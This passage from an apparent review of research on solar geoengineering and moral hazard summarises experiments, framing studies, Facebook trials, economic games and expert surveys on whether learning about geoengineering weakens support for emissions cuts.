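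The equivalence tests ruled out increases or decreases of at least 5 percentage points in the share of people donating, 6 points in petition clicks, 0.21 points in support for the tax and 0.20 points in intentions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo concluded that moral hazard is either absent or negligible.

"Negligibly" is a little strong. When only about 15% of people donate, a fall of 5 points would mean losing a third of the donors, which would matter to a climate charity. The estimate suggests that any fall was smaller than that, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +4 points. But support for the tax was 0.08 points lower after adjustment (p = 0.083), and when the researchers tried a tighter limit of about 0.14 points, they could not rule out a fall of that size. Their data exclude a large loss of support for the tax but not a small one.

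One comparison did show a statistically significant difference: people who had read about solar geoengineering were less inclined to cut their own emissions than people who had read about ordinary mitigation (scores of 3.25 and 3.45). Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo had not planned this comparison in advance, and they do not count the difference as moral hazard, because intentions were about as low after a text on racism. They are right if people hear about solar geoengineering in addition to what they already hear about mitigation. But if newspapers run articles about solar geoengineering in place of articles about cutting emissions, the mitigation text is the better baseline, and readers end up less inclined to cut their emissions than they would have been.

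### Hearing about aerosols and emissions cuts together

Antoan and colleagues designed their experiment partly to separate these possibilities. On 30 April 2024 they surveyed 2,509 US residents, with quotas for gender and party. Everyone, including the comparison group, first read that carbon dioxide acts like a blanket and that past emissions will keep warming the planet for hundreds or thousands of years. The researchers then divided people at random into four groups:

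- The control group read nothing more.
- The decarbonisation group read that cutting emissions is essential, with a list of steps to take.
- The SAI group read that emissions cuts will not immediately repair the atmosphere, so scientists are studying other ways to cool the planet. The text then described SAI and some of its risks and benefits.
- The last group read both messages, with decarbonisation first.

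The text on stratospheric aerosol injection did not state whether aerosols would replace emissions cuts or add to them, so readers had to decide for themselves.

Most people who read about SAI learned something. The survey listed four technologies and asked which ones some experts consider promising. About 70% of those who had read about SAI chose the release of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, compared with about 20% of the others. Some of that 20% were probably guessing, since two of the technologies on the list were made up.

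The main outcome was an index of support for eight policies: an international emissions treaty, stricter fuel standards, renewable energy subsidies, a carbon tax, more nuclear power, rules on saving energy, cuts in industrial emissions, and funding for clean energy research. All the estimated effects on the index were positive, but none was statistically significant. Reading both messages raised support by 0.053 standard deviations compared with reading neither (p = 0.099). A change of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of support to about the 52nd.

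An estimate of 0.053 with a p-value of 0.099 implies a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.12. The result is not significant at the 5% level, but the interval still leaves room for hardly any fall in support, along with a modest rise. Only the lower end matters here, because moral hazard is the claim that support falls. For the SAI message alone, the estimate was also above zero, and with groups of similar size, a fall of more than about 0.06 is unlikely.

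The precision comes from the study's design as well as its sample size. Before participants read any message, Antoan and colleagues asked about their ideology, how concerned they were about warming, what they thought caused it and whether they felt able to do something about it. The researchers could then adjust for these answers without the problem they had found in earlier work. They also filed their analysis plan before collecting the data, which made it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gave a favourable result. They believed they were the first to do this for an experiment on SAI information, although Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo had done so for their study of solar geoengineering.

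The researchers also looked at subgroups, since an average can hide opposite reactions. Among people who were initially unconcerned or only slightly concerned about global warming, SAI information appeared to raise support for the policies by about 0.12 standard deviations. The difference between this group and everyone else just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The pattern was similar for people who were not liberals and for those who doubted that humans cause most of the warming. One explanation is a ceiling effect, since people who already strongly supported all eight policies could not report more support.

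The table below gives the main results of the six studies. For Merk and colleagues and for Cherry and colleagues, it includes both the raw and the adjusted difference.

| Study | People | Information and comparison | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merk and colleagues | 658 Germans | SAI text, against basic climate text | Offsets bought, out of 10 | +0.59 raw (not significant); +0.77 adjusted (p = 0.011) |
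| Fairbrother | Nationally representative British sample | Brief introduction to solar geoengineering, against none | Willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy | None for most people |
| Cherry and colleagues | 1,571 US adults | Summary of solar geoengineering, against none | Vote for a carbon tax | +3.2 points raw (p = 0.172); +3.5 points adjusted (p = 0.040) |
| Austin and Converse | 2,514 people in eight US experiments | Realistic information on climate engineering | Commitment to mitigation | No strong or reliable effect |
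| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | 2,284 US adults | Solar geoengineering text, against a text on racism | Climate donation; petition click; carbon tax support (1–5); intention to cut emissions (1–5) | +0.6 points (p = 0.711); −0.4 points (p = 0.823); −0.08 (p = 0.083); −0.03 (p = 0.628), all adjusted |
| Antoan and colleagues | 2,509 US residents | SAI and decarbonisation texts together, against neither | Index of support for eight policies | +0.053 standard deviations (p = 0.099) |

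The outcomes, which include buying an offset, clicking a link and approving of a treaty, are too different to average into a single number, even on a common scale.

### Why the news might make people keener to cut emissions

Merk and colleagues considered two ways the reverse effect could arise. People might take climate change more seriously once they learn that scientists are considering such a drastic response, which the researchers called a "clarion call". Or people might dislike the idea of aerosols so much that they want emissions to fall fast enough to avoid using them.

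In the German experiment, 42% of those who read about SAI said it had made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3% said less. But alarm did not explain the extra offsets, because people whose alarm had not changed bought at least as many of them as people who had become more alarmed.

Merk and colleagues therefore preferred the second explanation. Purchases rose among people who thought SAI largely ineffective or could not judge it, and among people who opposed laboratory research on it or were unsure. Yet they also rose among people who accepted the research, which is hard to explain by dislike. The researchers suggested that someone can support studying an emergency measure and still hope to avoid using it. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation hard to test because it then fits supporters and opponents equally well.

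People who thought stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would work are the most relevant to moral hazard, because those who expected it to fail had no reason to reduce their own efforts on its account. This group did not buy significantly fewer carbon offsets than the comparison group.

Antoan and colleagues found clearer signs of both reactions in people's beliefs. SAI information increased agreement that, without emissions cuts now, the world would probably have to use unproven and harmful technologies later (by 0.195 standard deviations). It reduced belief that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts (by 0.144). The decarbonisation message also reduced this belief, but by less. Concern about warming rose significantly among people who read only the SAI message, but not among those who read both messages.

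These changes in belief are larger than any change in policy support, perhaps partly because the belief questions closely matched the text participants had read. Someone who has just read about the risks of spraying sulphur is primed to agree that future technologies could be harmful. People have usually held their views on a carbon tax for years, and a paragraph about aerosols gives them little reason to change those views.

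Among people who read only the SAI message, belief that emissions cuts would limit future warming fell slightly in the estimates, whereas it rose by 0.079 standard deviations among those who read both messages. The opening of the SAI text probably caused the fall by pointing out that emissions cuts do not repair the atmosphere immediately. This is true and hard to leave out of an honest explanation of why people study aerosols, so it makes sense to explain in the same place what the cuts do achieve.

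Researchers disagree about who is most likely to show the reverse effect. In the carbon tax experiment, Cherry and colleagues found it among people with egalitarian views, whose support rose from 79.8% to 86.1%, and among people who put the community before the individual. Support among people with hierarchical or individualistic views did not change. Many egalitarians probably call themselves liberals, but liberals were the group in which Antoan and colleagues found no increase. Because the two results conflict, neither is a good basis for predicting how a particular audience will react.

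People's opinions about moral hazard are also weak evidence of whether it occurs. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, asked 610 people in the UK how convincing they found the argument when applied to themselves, to other people and to politicians. Merk and colleagues cite this study among several in which lay people found the argument persuasive. But people can believe that geoengineering will cause complacency without becoming complacent themselves, and experiments that measure what people do have found little sign of complacency.

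### What a short survey cannot measure

All of these experiments use a brief text, and most measure responses within minutes. In real life, people would hear about solar geoengineering repeatedly over years, from sources they trust and others they don't. A small effect might fade by the next day or build up over time, and a single survey cannot show which. This limitation applies equally to moral hazard and the reverse effect.

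Careful design can also make an effect harder to find. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo acknowledged that placing the climate text among other subjects may have made it too subtle or tired their participants. Few of the outcomes cost people much money, and none resembles paying higher energy bills for twenty years. Answering a question about a carbon tax costs nothing, and participants could donate at most 30 pence. The German offsets involved more money, but the researchers had supplied it.

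The participants also responded individually, whereas climate policy depends on what people expect of one another. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) studied this in a group game and found that solar geoengineering generally increased cooperation on mitigation.

Antoan and colleagues concluded from their results that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research, provided the public hears realistic messages. In an online geoengineering discussion group, a contributor named Olaf called this "a huge leap". He wrote that he would expect a short text to have small effects, but that public opinion is not the main route by which solar geoengineering could weaken mitigation. In his view, elites would probably decide on its use, and research could be used to justify weaker targets through politics, markets and institutions. He added that most Americans already tell pollsters they want faster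 climate action, so public support evidently does not determine policy.

He is right that the conclusion goes further than the data, because the experiments test only one link in the causal chain, for one kind of person. But his objection also limits what critics of research can claim. Those who say the public will relax about cutting emissions when it hears of a fallback are making a prediction about citizens, and so far citizens given neutral information have not behaved that way.

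The experiments also compare people who have just learned of solar geoengineering with people who mostly have not, whereas a decision about research changes only how well people understand it. The texts in these studies described SAI as risky and unproven because it is today. If research showed that aerosols were safer than people had feared, an accurate text would be more encouraging, and the reaction might change. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that a highly optimistic description could reduce Americans' support for emissions cuts, which is a reason to study how people hear about the technology and from whom.

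## How framing, messenger and audience change the response

Raimi and colleagues gave Americans accounts of geoengineering that presented it as a major solution to climate change, as disastrous, or as a small part of a larger answer, and then asked about policies for cutting emissions. Antoan and colleagues later used eight of those policies in their own index, so the two experiments measured much the same thing, though their participants had read different texts.

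The optimistic account suggested that, with geoengineering, "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change. People who read it worried less about the climate, and their support for emissions cuts fell. The moderate account did not have this effect.

This is what the moral hazard objection predicts. In McLaren's terms, the optimistic account made geoengineering seem much more valuable as a substitute for emissions cuts than it is likely to be. Most other experiments used more cautious texts, which may be why they found so little of this effect.

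The alarming account also lowered support for emissions cuts, even though its readers came to see geoengineering as riskier. This is harder to explain, because Merk and colleagues had suggested that people who dislike the idea of aerosols become keener to cut emissions to avoid them. Perhaps a frightening account makes people feel that the problem is hopeless, or puts them off climate policy in general. Stressing the dangers of geoengineering does not reliably protect support for mitigation.

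### Carbon removal and the sense of threat

An earlier experiment on carbon dioxide removal (CDR) also pointed to reduced worry as the cause. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues surveyed 984 American adults. Reading about certain kinds of CDR made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported mitigation policies less.

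EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reported that this happened with direct air capture (machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air) and with power stations that burn plants and store the carbon dioxide. The pattern held across the political spectrum and was strongest among conservatives. Reading about planting forests did not lower support, and raised it among conservatives. People may regard forests as more natural, or may not expect them to remove enough carbon to reduce the threat much.

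Campbell-Arvai and colleagues described the fall in support as indirect, which means that they estimated it from two links:

indirect effect = (effect of the text on perceived threat) × (effect of perceived threat on support)

Suppose a text lowers perceived threat by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of threat adds 0.5 to support. The indirect effect on support is then −0.05. If the text also raises support by 0.05 by persuading some readers that the problem is worth tackling, total support does not change.

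The second link, between feeling threatened and supporting climate policy, is less secure than the first because the researchers randomly assigned the texts but not how threatened people felt. People who feel threatened by climate change may support climate policy for other reasons, such as their politics. Kim Wolske, one of the researchers, told EPIC that discussing CDR undermines support even among moderates and liberals, but an indirect effect alone does not show that total support fell.

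In 2022 the same four researchers, including Hart and Campbell-Arvai, ran two experiments to test whether differences in how people describe CDR could explain the conflicting results. This time they found no loss of support for climate policy, according to CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*, a summary from a policy centre at the University of Michigan. The 2017 result may therefore depend on details of the texts. It also may not apply to aerosols, because CDR acts on the cause of warming and people could more reasonably see it as a replacement for emissions cuts.

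### An experiment with Facebook advertisements

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner (2024) tested messages on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They paid for advertisements on the Facebook page of a large American environmental organisation, and about 340,000 users saw one. As signs of engagement with climate policy, they counted "likes" of the organisation's page, which users' friends could see, and newsletter sign-ups, which were private but took more effort.

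The first experiment ran for four days in June 2018 and reached 171,607 users. Each post about solar geoengineering had a counterpart that did not mention it. One post asked whether solar geoengineering could help address climate change and invited users to promote "sensible" policy, while its counterpart asked the same about clean technology. Another pair replaced "sensible" with "rational", and a third presented the technology as a fix for rising temperatures. The last pair used a picture of "madmen" and attacked the oil industry, with one post calling solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse against climate action" and the other saying that Big Oil was "still making excuses".

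Overall, 1.88% of users liked the page. Merk and Wagner compared the posts in four audiences, ranging from likely supporters of the organisation to people interested in "chemtrails", the conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray chemicals. Mentioning solar geoengineering made no significant difference in any audience.

The "madmen" posts did produce a difference among users interested in the environment. Naming solar geoengineering raised likes by 0.61 percentage points among conservatives and lowered them by 0.74 among liberals. But Merk and Wagner traced both changes to the counterpart post, which attacked the oil industry without mentioning solar geoengineering. Liberals particularly liked that post, and it put conservatives off. Adding solar geoengineering seems mainly to have weakened the attack, so the result is poor evidence that extreme claims about geoengineering change people's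 commitment to emissions cuts.

In the chemtrails audience, 2.83% liked the page after the "madmen" post on solar geoengineering, compared with 0.73% after the "sensible" one. These percentages represent only 14 and 3 likes, respectively.

Two further experiments in spring 2019 reached about 91,000 and 82,000 users interested in the environment. A plain post asked for help cutting emissions. A second post described solar geoengineering, told readers not to let it distract them, and made the same request. A third said that solar geoengineering could limit climate change without emissions cuts, and asked for help exploring it. Two similar posts covered CDR. The table shows the percentage of users who responded to the plain post and to the solar geoengineering posts.

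| Response and audience | Emissions cuts only | "Don't be distracted" | Solar geoengineering instead of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, liberals | 2.06 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Newsletter, moderates | 1.34 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Newsletter, conservatives | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Likes, liberals | 2.70 | 3.07 | 2.74 |
| Likes, moderates | 2.55 | 3.56 | 2.40 |
| Likes, conservatives | 3.32 | 2.86 | 2.80 |

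Merk and Wagner concluded that there was little or no support for either moral hazard or the reverse effect. This fits the results for likes well, but the newsletter results less well. Among liberals, the two posts on solar geoengineering drew 39% and 57% fewer sign-ups than the plain post, both highly significant differences. Sign-ups also fell among moderates, though less clearly for the post that offered geoengineering as a replacement.

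The fall in sign-ups has more than one explanation. Users who ignored an invitation to explore solar geoengineering may have disliked the idea regardless of whether they supported emissions cuts. The "don't be distracted" post is a better test because it made the same request as the plain post, and it drew the fewest sign-ups from liberals. But it was also longer and began by describing an unfamiliar technology, so users may have lost interest before reaching the request. It did better than the plain post at attracting likes from moderates.

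Facebook's software also helped choose who saw each advertisement. Merk and Wagner limited its influence by targeting liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, but the software could still have shown different posts to different kinds of people within each group. The experiment had an enormous sample and a realistic setting, but it had weaker control and measured only a very small commitment. Its most practical finding is that an environmental group may lose some of its audience's attention by mentioning solar geoengineering, even to warn against it.

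### How politics and values affect the response

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, expected people's values to matter more than the amount of information they received. According to their theory, people accept or reject evidence of a risk partly to stay in agreement with the groups they belong to. Those who favour hierarchy and individual freedom may therefore resist evidence of climate change less if the proposed response demonstrates human ingenuity instead of restricting business.

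An earlier draft, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, describes the Cultural Cognition Project's experiment. About 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England, read one of three invented news stories. In the first, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide, and in the second they called for investment in geoengineering as a more effective alternative. The third, a control, was about a town's rules for funding traffic lights. Everyone then read the same alarming scientific article, according to which the damage from carbon dioxide would last more than a thousand years, and judged how convincing it was.

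People with opposing values disagreed less about the article after reading the geoengineering story than after reading the one about stricter limits. They disagreed about as much as people who had read about traffic lights, so the geoengineering story neither increased polarisation nor reduced it. Compared with people who had read about stricter limits, hierarchical individualists found the article more convincing, and people with egalitarian and communitarian values found it less convincing. The smaller disagreement therefore came partly from weaker belief among people who usually accept climate science.

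Concern about climate change was slightly higher after the geoengineering story than after the one about traffic lights. Kahan said in the World Economic Forum's *Will geoengineering end the debate over climate change?* (2015) that the result cast doubt on the idea that geoengineering would make the public complacent. But the experiment did not measure support for emissions cuts, and someone who reads that geoengineering works better than limiting emissions could become more worried about warming but less willing to pay for those limits.

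The geoengineering story was also misleading. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, pointed out that the story called limiting emissions "a wasteful and futile strategy" and promised to spare consumers and businesses heavy costs. Kahan and colleagues described geoengineering as a supplement to emissions cuts, but Skuce argued that they had tested misinformation about a painless substitute. He suspected that hierarchical individualists would like the idea less if they knew it might need new taxes and global agreements.

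That criticism makes the experiment less useful as a guide to honest communication but more interesting as a test of hype. The optimistic account used by Raimi and colleagues lowered worry, but the one in this experiment did not, perhaps because an alarming article followed it. Raimi and colleagues also found no sign that reading about geoengineering made conservatives less sceptical of human-caused climate change.

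In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, Corner and Pidgeon gave British participants a factsheet that ended with a quotation from a fictional professor. In one version he warned that geoengineering would distract people from cutting emissions. In another he welcomed it because people could keep driving and flying, and in the control version he only described the technology. Participants found the warning the most convincing, especially if they were not sceptical about climate change.

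Participants then rated how far the prospect of geoengineering would weaken their own efforts and those of other people and politicians. Climate sceptics, people of higher social status and people who placed a high value on wealth and power were more likely to say that they would do less themselves. Members of environmental groups and people who placed a high value on others' welfare were more likely to expect other people and politicians to do less.

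If wealthier people did ease off, the effect on emissions could be larger than the average response suggests, because they usually have larger carbon footprints. Sceptics may matter less, since many of them were already making little effort. But participants in the British survey were predicting their own behaviour, and some may have been expressing their dislike of climate policy. The survey is therefore better evidence of who finds geoengineering an attractive excuse to ease off than of who would do so. Antoan and colleagues, who tested reactions directly, saw no drop in policy support among less concerned participants.

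### Attitudes in richer and poorer countries

Evidence from poorer countries comes mainly from opinion surveys, which can show what people expect but not how information changes their behaviour.

In the largest of these surveys, Chad Baum and colleagues (2024) asked 30,284 people in 30 countries about solar geoengineering and carbon dioxide removal (CDR). People in the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) supported the technologies more than people in richer countries did and expected more benefit from them. They also worried more that the technologies could undermine mitigation and that solar geoengineering could spread risks unfairly between rich and poor countries.

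Respondents in the Global South could support these technologies and still expect them to weaken efforts to cut emissions. They were younger on average and felt more exposed to climate change, so they had more to gain if the technologies worked. They may also have been thinking of the governments and companies of rich countries when they considered who would cut emissions less.

The survey gives critics of research some support, because it shows that the worry about deterrence extends beyond Western academics and campaigners. But many of the people who share the worry still favour the technologies, which makes it harder for critics to speak for the Global South as a whole.

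### What people hear outside experiments

If wording can change how people respond to solar geoengineering, its effect on public opinion depends partly on who describes it to them. Raimi said on *Nature vs. Unnature*, a Resources Radio podcast episode, that because most people have never heard of solar geoengineering, the first people to explain it may shape how the public sees it.

Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public response to solar geoengineering*, found that themes from recent news reports had a "powerful and durable" effect on Americans' beliefs about aerosol injection and their support for it. Negative messages may be more influential than positive ones. *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering* found that negative messages changed Americans' support for a research programme more. Neither result shows that these messages would also change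 support for emissions cuts.

Other evidence suggests that wording has a limited effect. In the British survey, the professor's arguments did not significantly change people's support for geoengineering or their own willingness to act. In the Facebook experiment, calling solar geoengineering a "techno-fix" made no significant difference. A description of geoengineering probably affects support for emissions cuts only if it changes how threatening climate change seems or how completely geoengineering appears to solve it.

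The speaker's identity may also matter, though researchers have tested it less. In nationally representative samples from Mexico, Britain and the United States, people showed some sign of preferring that universities, rather than start-up companies, do the work. Companies that hope to sell the technology and some opponents of climate regulation have a reason to describe it favourably, but the public may also trust them less.

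The balanced texts used in experiments are probably unlike much of what people see about geoengineering. Merk and Wagner noted that conspiracy theories appear to dominate discussion of it on social media. In June 2018, Facebook listed about 630,000 users interested in the chemtrails theory and 314,000 interested in climate engineering, with an unknown overlap. Someone who believes governments are already secretly spraying the sky is unlikely to respond like a survey participant who has just read a careful paragraph about future risks.

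According to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, English-language news coverage of CDR has grown strongly, and journalists tend to confuse removing carbon dioxide with avoiding emissions. That confusion could make removal look like a replacement for emissions cuts even where nobody intended to present it that way. Solar geoengineering is harder to confuse with emissions cuts, but a headline about "stopping global warming" could have the same effect.

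People can reach a more cautious view when they have time to discuss the subject. CSPO's *Climate Conundrum* (2026), from a science policy group at Arizona State University, describes forums in Boston and Vancouver where 113 people spent a full day discussing climate policy and carbon dioxide removal (CDR). They mostly saw CDR as a supplement to other measures and emphasised emissions cuts and adaptation. The forums had no comparison group, and few people will ever spend a day on the subject, so the results better reflect informed opinion than the effect of everyday news.

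The effect of real coverage depends on the mix of accounts. If wᵢ is the share of people who mainly hear account i, and eᵢ is its effect on their support for emissions cuts, then:

average effect = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Raimi and colleagues found that both optimistic and alarming accounts of solar geoengineering lowered support for emissions cuts. If that pattern is general, the effects of hype and alarm do not cancel out, and a debate between enthusiasts and alarmists could weaken support even if a careful explanation would not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the public hears a moderate account that has no effect, a quarter hears an optimistic one that lowers support by 0.2 standard deviations, and a quarter hears an alarming one that lowers it by 0.1. Average support would fall by 0.075 standard deviations.

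Participants in that experiment did not read the two extremes together, and people who hear both might settle on a moderate view. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group both an enthusiast's article and an alarmist's, giving another group a single balanced article, and comparing the groups' support for emissions cuts several weeks later.

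## Laboratory games, policymakers and experts

Governments decide how far to cut emissions partly by guessing what other governments will do. Solar geoengineering, a cheap technology that any one of them could use, may change those guesses. Economists and political scientists study this by having small groups play games for real money.

### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

Many of these experiments build on the collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Each player receives some money and can pay part of it into a shared fund. If the fund reaches a target, everyone keeps their remaining money. If it falls short, a simulated disaster strikes with a known probability, and everyone loses their remaining money.

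Suppose four players have $20 each and the target is $40. If each pays $10, each keeps $10. If nobody pays and disaster strikes with probability p, each keeps 20 × (1 − p) dollars on average. When p is 0.9, that is $2, so the group does better by paying. When p is below 0.5, the group does better on average by taking the risk.

Even when the danger is high, a player may have reason not to pay. A player who expects the other three to cover the $40 can keep the full $20. A player who expects the others to pay a total of only $10 should also keep the money, because an extra $20 would still leave the fund short. Paying makes sense only for a player who thinks their money might decide whether the fund reaches $40, so the outcome depends heavily on what players believe about one another.

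In some versions the loss shrinks steadily as the fund grows. This is closer to climate change, where every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided reduces the warming a little.

### Adding solar geoengineering to the game

In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) used a game with gradual losses to test for moral hazard. They recruited 120 students from Appalachian State University in North Carolina to play online in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, every student received 100 units of game money and decided how much to invest in mitigation, which reduced the whole group's losses. The group would have done best if everyone had invested everything, but a purely selfish player would have invested nothing.

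The students could not talk to one another, and the groups changed after every round. The researchers paid them based on their results in two randomly chosen rounds, an average of about $21 for just over an hour.

The rules stayed the same throughout for 63 of the students. The other 57 played five rounds under those rules and then ten with an extra stage, in which each student saw how much the group had invested in mitigation and then chose a level of solar geoengineering. It cost nothing to use, and the highest level anyone chose applied to all three players. It could make up for some but not all of the missing mitigation. Players preferred different levels and lost money if there was too much or too little.

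In the first five rounds, the two sets of students invested almost the same amount, averaging 47.7 and 48.1 units. In the last ten rounds, students without solar geoengineering invested 32.6 units and students with it invested 41.0, about a quarter more. The difference was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between participants, rounds and sessions (p = 0.029).

Both sets of students still invested less than in the opening rounds, as usually happens in games of this kind, so solar geoengineering slowed the decline but did not reverse it. Novelty may explain part of the gap, because contributions in such games can jump after a pause or restart, and only one set of students received a new stage.

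Cherry and colleagues suggested that the students were trying to restrain one another. On average, the groups deployed about 25% more solar geoengineering than was best for them, and in about 80% of cases the player who wanted the most set the level. Economists call such a player a "free driver", by analogy with the free rider who leaves the work to others. More mitigation gives the free driver less reason to deploy solar geoengineering.

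This is a strategic version of the reverse effect, and it should be strongest among players who fear what others will choose. But investment rose among students with all preferences, including those who wanted the most geoengineering and so had no reason to fear that others would choose too much. The threat of a free driver is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### When the technology might fail

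The students in that game knew exactly what solar geoengineering would do, but Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023) made its effects uncertain in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*. In their experiment, 104 people played twelve rounds in groups of four, and 48 of them could use solar geoengineering. Each group held 200 tokens, sometimes divided unequally. Each token contributed to the fund protected 1% of the tokens members kept, so 100 tokens protected everything.

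If a group fell short of 100, any member could deploy solar geoengineering for everyone at no cost. It worked with probability π, and all four then kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise they lost everything. The players knew π before they decided how much to pay in.

If the group has paid G tokens, each player is sure of keeping G% of what they have left. Somebody who cares only about average earnings should therefore deploy the technology when:

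π > G / 100

With 80 tokens in the fund, deployment is worth the risk if it works 90% of the time, but not if it works 50% of the time.

For players of this kind, theory predicts that solar geoengineering will either reduce contributions or leave them unchanged. The actual players mostly did something else:

| Chance that geoengineering works | Average group contribution (tokens) | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players choosing to deploy, where the group fell short |
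|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | 77.9 | 7.7% | – |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |

Contributions rose significantly whenever geoengineering had at least a 50% chance of failing. The players had good reason to worry about each other's choices, because if each of four people has a 15.3% chance of deploying the technology, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.847⁴, or about 49%.

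When geoengineering was 90% likely to work, contributions fell by 16%. Cherry and colleagues did not find this fall statistically significant, but their finding is based on only 36 group results, so it is weak evidence that contributions do not fall when a fallback is reliable.

Comparing groups with different chances of success (π) is most useful for decisions about research, because research would change how well governments expect the technology to work. Groups with a 90% chance of success contributed 28 fewer tokens than groups with a 50% chance. Research that made solar geoengineering look much safer could therefore weaken mitigation, even if the existence of a risky version strengthens it. However, no known form of solar geoengineering would remove all the damage from climate change, so the 90% case describes a better technology than any currently known.

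### Expecting other people to slacken

The players in these games all had the same role. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, instead made one player in each group the "policymaker", who decided whether to use geoengineering against a simulated disaster. The others, the "citizens", decided how much to pay towards mitigation. Geoengineering could fail, but it could not make things worse.

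Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected citizens to contribute less, so they held the technology back, even though everyone would have been better off with it. Kline (2022) called this "moral hazard anticipation" in *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering*, a message to an online discussion group.

A policymaker who overestimates how much mitigation will slacken may reject a technology that would benefit the group. Let B be the benefit of using the technology, S the actual harm from slackening, and Ŝ the harm the policymaker expects. The policymaker ought to use the technology if B is greater than S, but will use it only if B is greater than Ŝ. Suppose, for illustration, that B is 10, S is 2 and Ŝ is 15. The policymaker refuses, and the group loses a net benefit of 8. A policymaker who underestimates the slackening could instead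 use the technology when S is greater than B.

The overestimate may also be hard to correct, because policymakers who never use the technology don't find out how citizens would have reacted. Citizens can also come to share the belief. In a game with a fixed target, people who expect everyone else to contribute less have less reason to contribute, so a prominent enough warning about complacency might itself reduce contributions.

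People also hold such beliefs outside the laboratory, as some members of environmental groups did in Corner and Pidgeon's British survey. If ministers hold a mistaken belief of this kind, they may reject useful research for fear of a public reaction that would not happen.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how ministers would behave. The policymaker in the game had no mitigation budget and could only use or refuse geoengineering, so the results could not show whether leaders themselves would weaken climate policy.

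### What a student game can show about governments

Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, defend this kind of experiment on the grounds that the researchers designed every financial incentive and so know them all. Researchers can also change one rule at a time and compare the results, which nobody could do with real governments. In the "backfire" game, for example, failed geoengineering costs the citizens money and leaves them still facing the disaster.

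The laboratory games are good for testing general claims about incentives. Contributions did not fall in every game, as they would have if a cheap fallback always made people contribute less. However, the games are a poor guide to the size of any effect on national emissions.

The students in the games faced different incentives from policymakers. A student who underinvested lost their own money within the hour, whereas a minister who weakens a climate target may save money before the next election, with most of the damage falling on other people decades later. Governments can also bargain, sign treaties and punish one another, while the students played without talking, with a changing set of strangers. No player represented coal interests or lobbied the policymaker.

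In the 2023 game, Cherry and colleagues gave half the players up to three times as many tokens as the rest. The extra contributions came mainly from these richer players. It would be encouraging if rich countries behaved the same way, but the gaps between countries are much wider, and a rich government may fear the technology less if it expects to control it.

### What negotiators and climate scientists think

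People who work on international climate policy are closer to the real decisions. *Climate experts’ views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change* (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, 2019) analysed the views of 723 of them. About 70% were delegates to the United Nations climate negotiations, and the rest were scientists involved with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They came from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering* (2019). The questions date from 2015, when countries were preparing their pledges for the Paris Agreement.

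The table shows the share who supported geoengineering on each question, leaving out people who did not know.

| Question | Negotiators | IPCC scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Is it important to include geoengineering in climate negotiations? | 50% | 31% |
| Should more investment go to research and development? | 64% | 31% |
| Would you favour large-scale deployment in a climate emergency? | 68% | 52% |

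The last question described a catastrophe that emissions cuts could no longer prevent, which makes support easier to give. Only the question about research named solar radiation management, so some people may have answered the others with carbon dioxide removal (CDR) in mind.

Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger also found that people who expected very bad effects of climate change in their own country were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to want more research, or 18 points after allowing for national income. Those who expected very bad effects on the world as a whole were 17 to 19 points less likely to want it. Support was also higher among people confident in countries' emissions pledges.

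Dannenberg wrote in *The future of geoengineering* that the researchers had expected support from experts who were disillusioned with mitigation and worried about the damage, but they found that pattern only for damage in the experts' home countries.

The experts with the least faith in emissions cuts were also the least keen on geoengineering. They should have been the keenest if experts saw it mainly as a replacement for failing cuts. Perhaps those who doubt that governments will keep their promises also doubt that governments could manage aerosols. Experts who thought it important to negotiate emissions targets, adaptation and other standard measures were also more likely to want geoengineering on the agenda. This suggests that they saw it as an addition to those measures, although some people may simply rate every item on a list as important.

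The survey does not show whether geoengineering would weaken these experts' commitment to mitigation, because none of the questions used in the analysis covered this.

### How specialists would divide a climate budget

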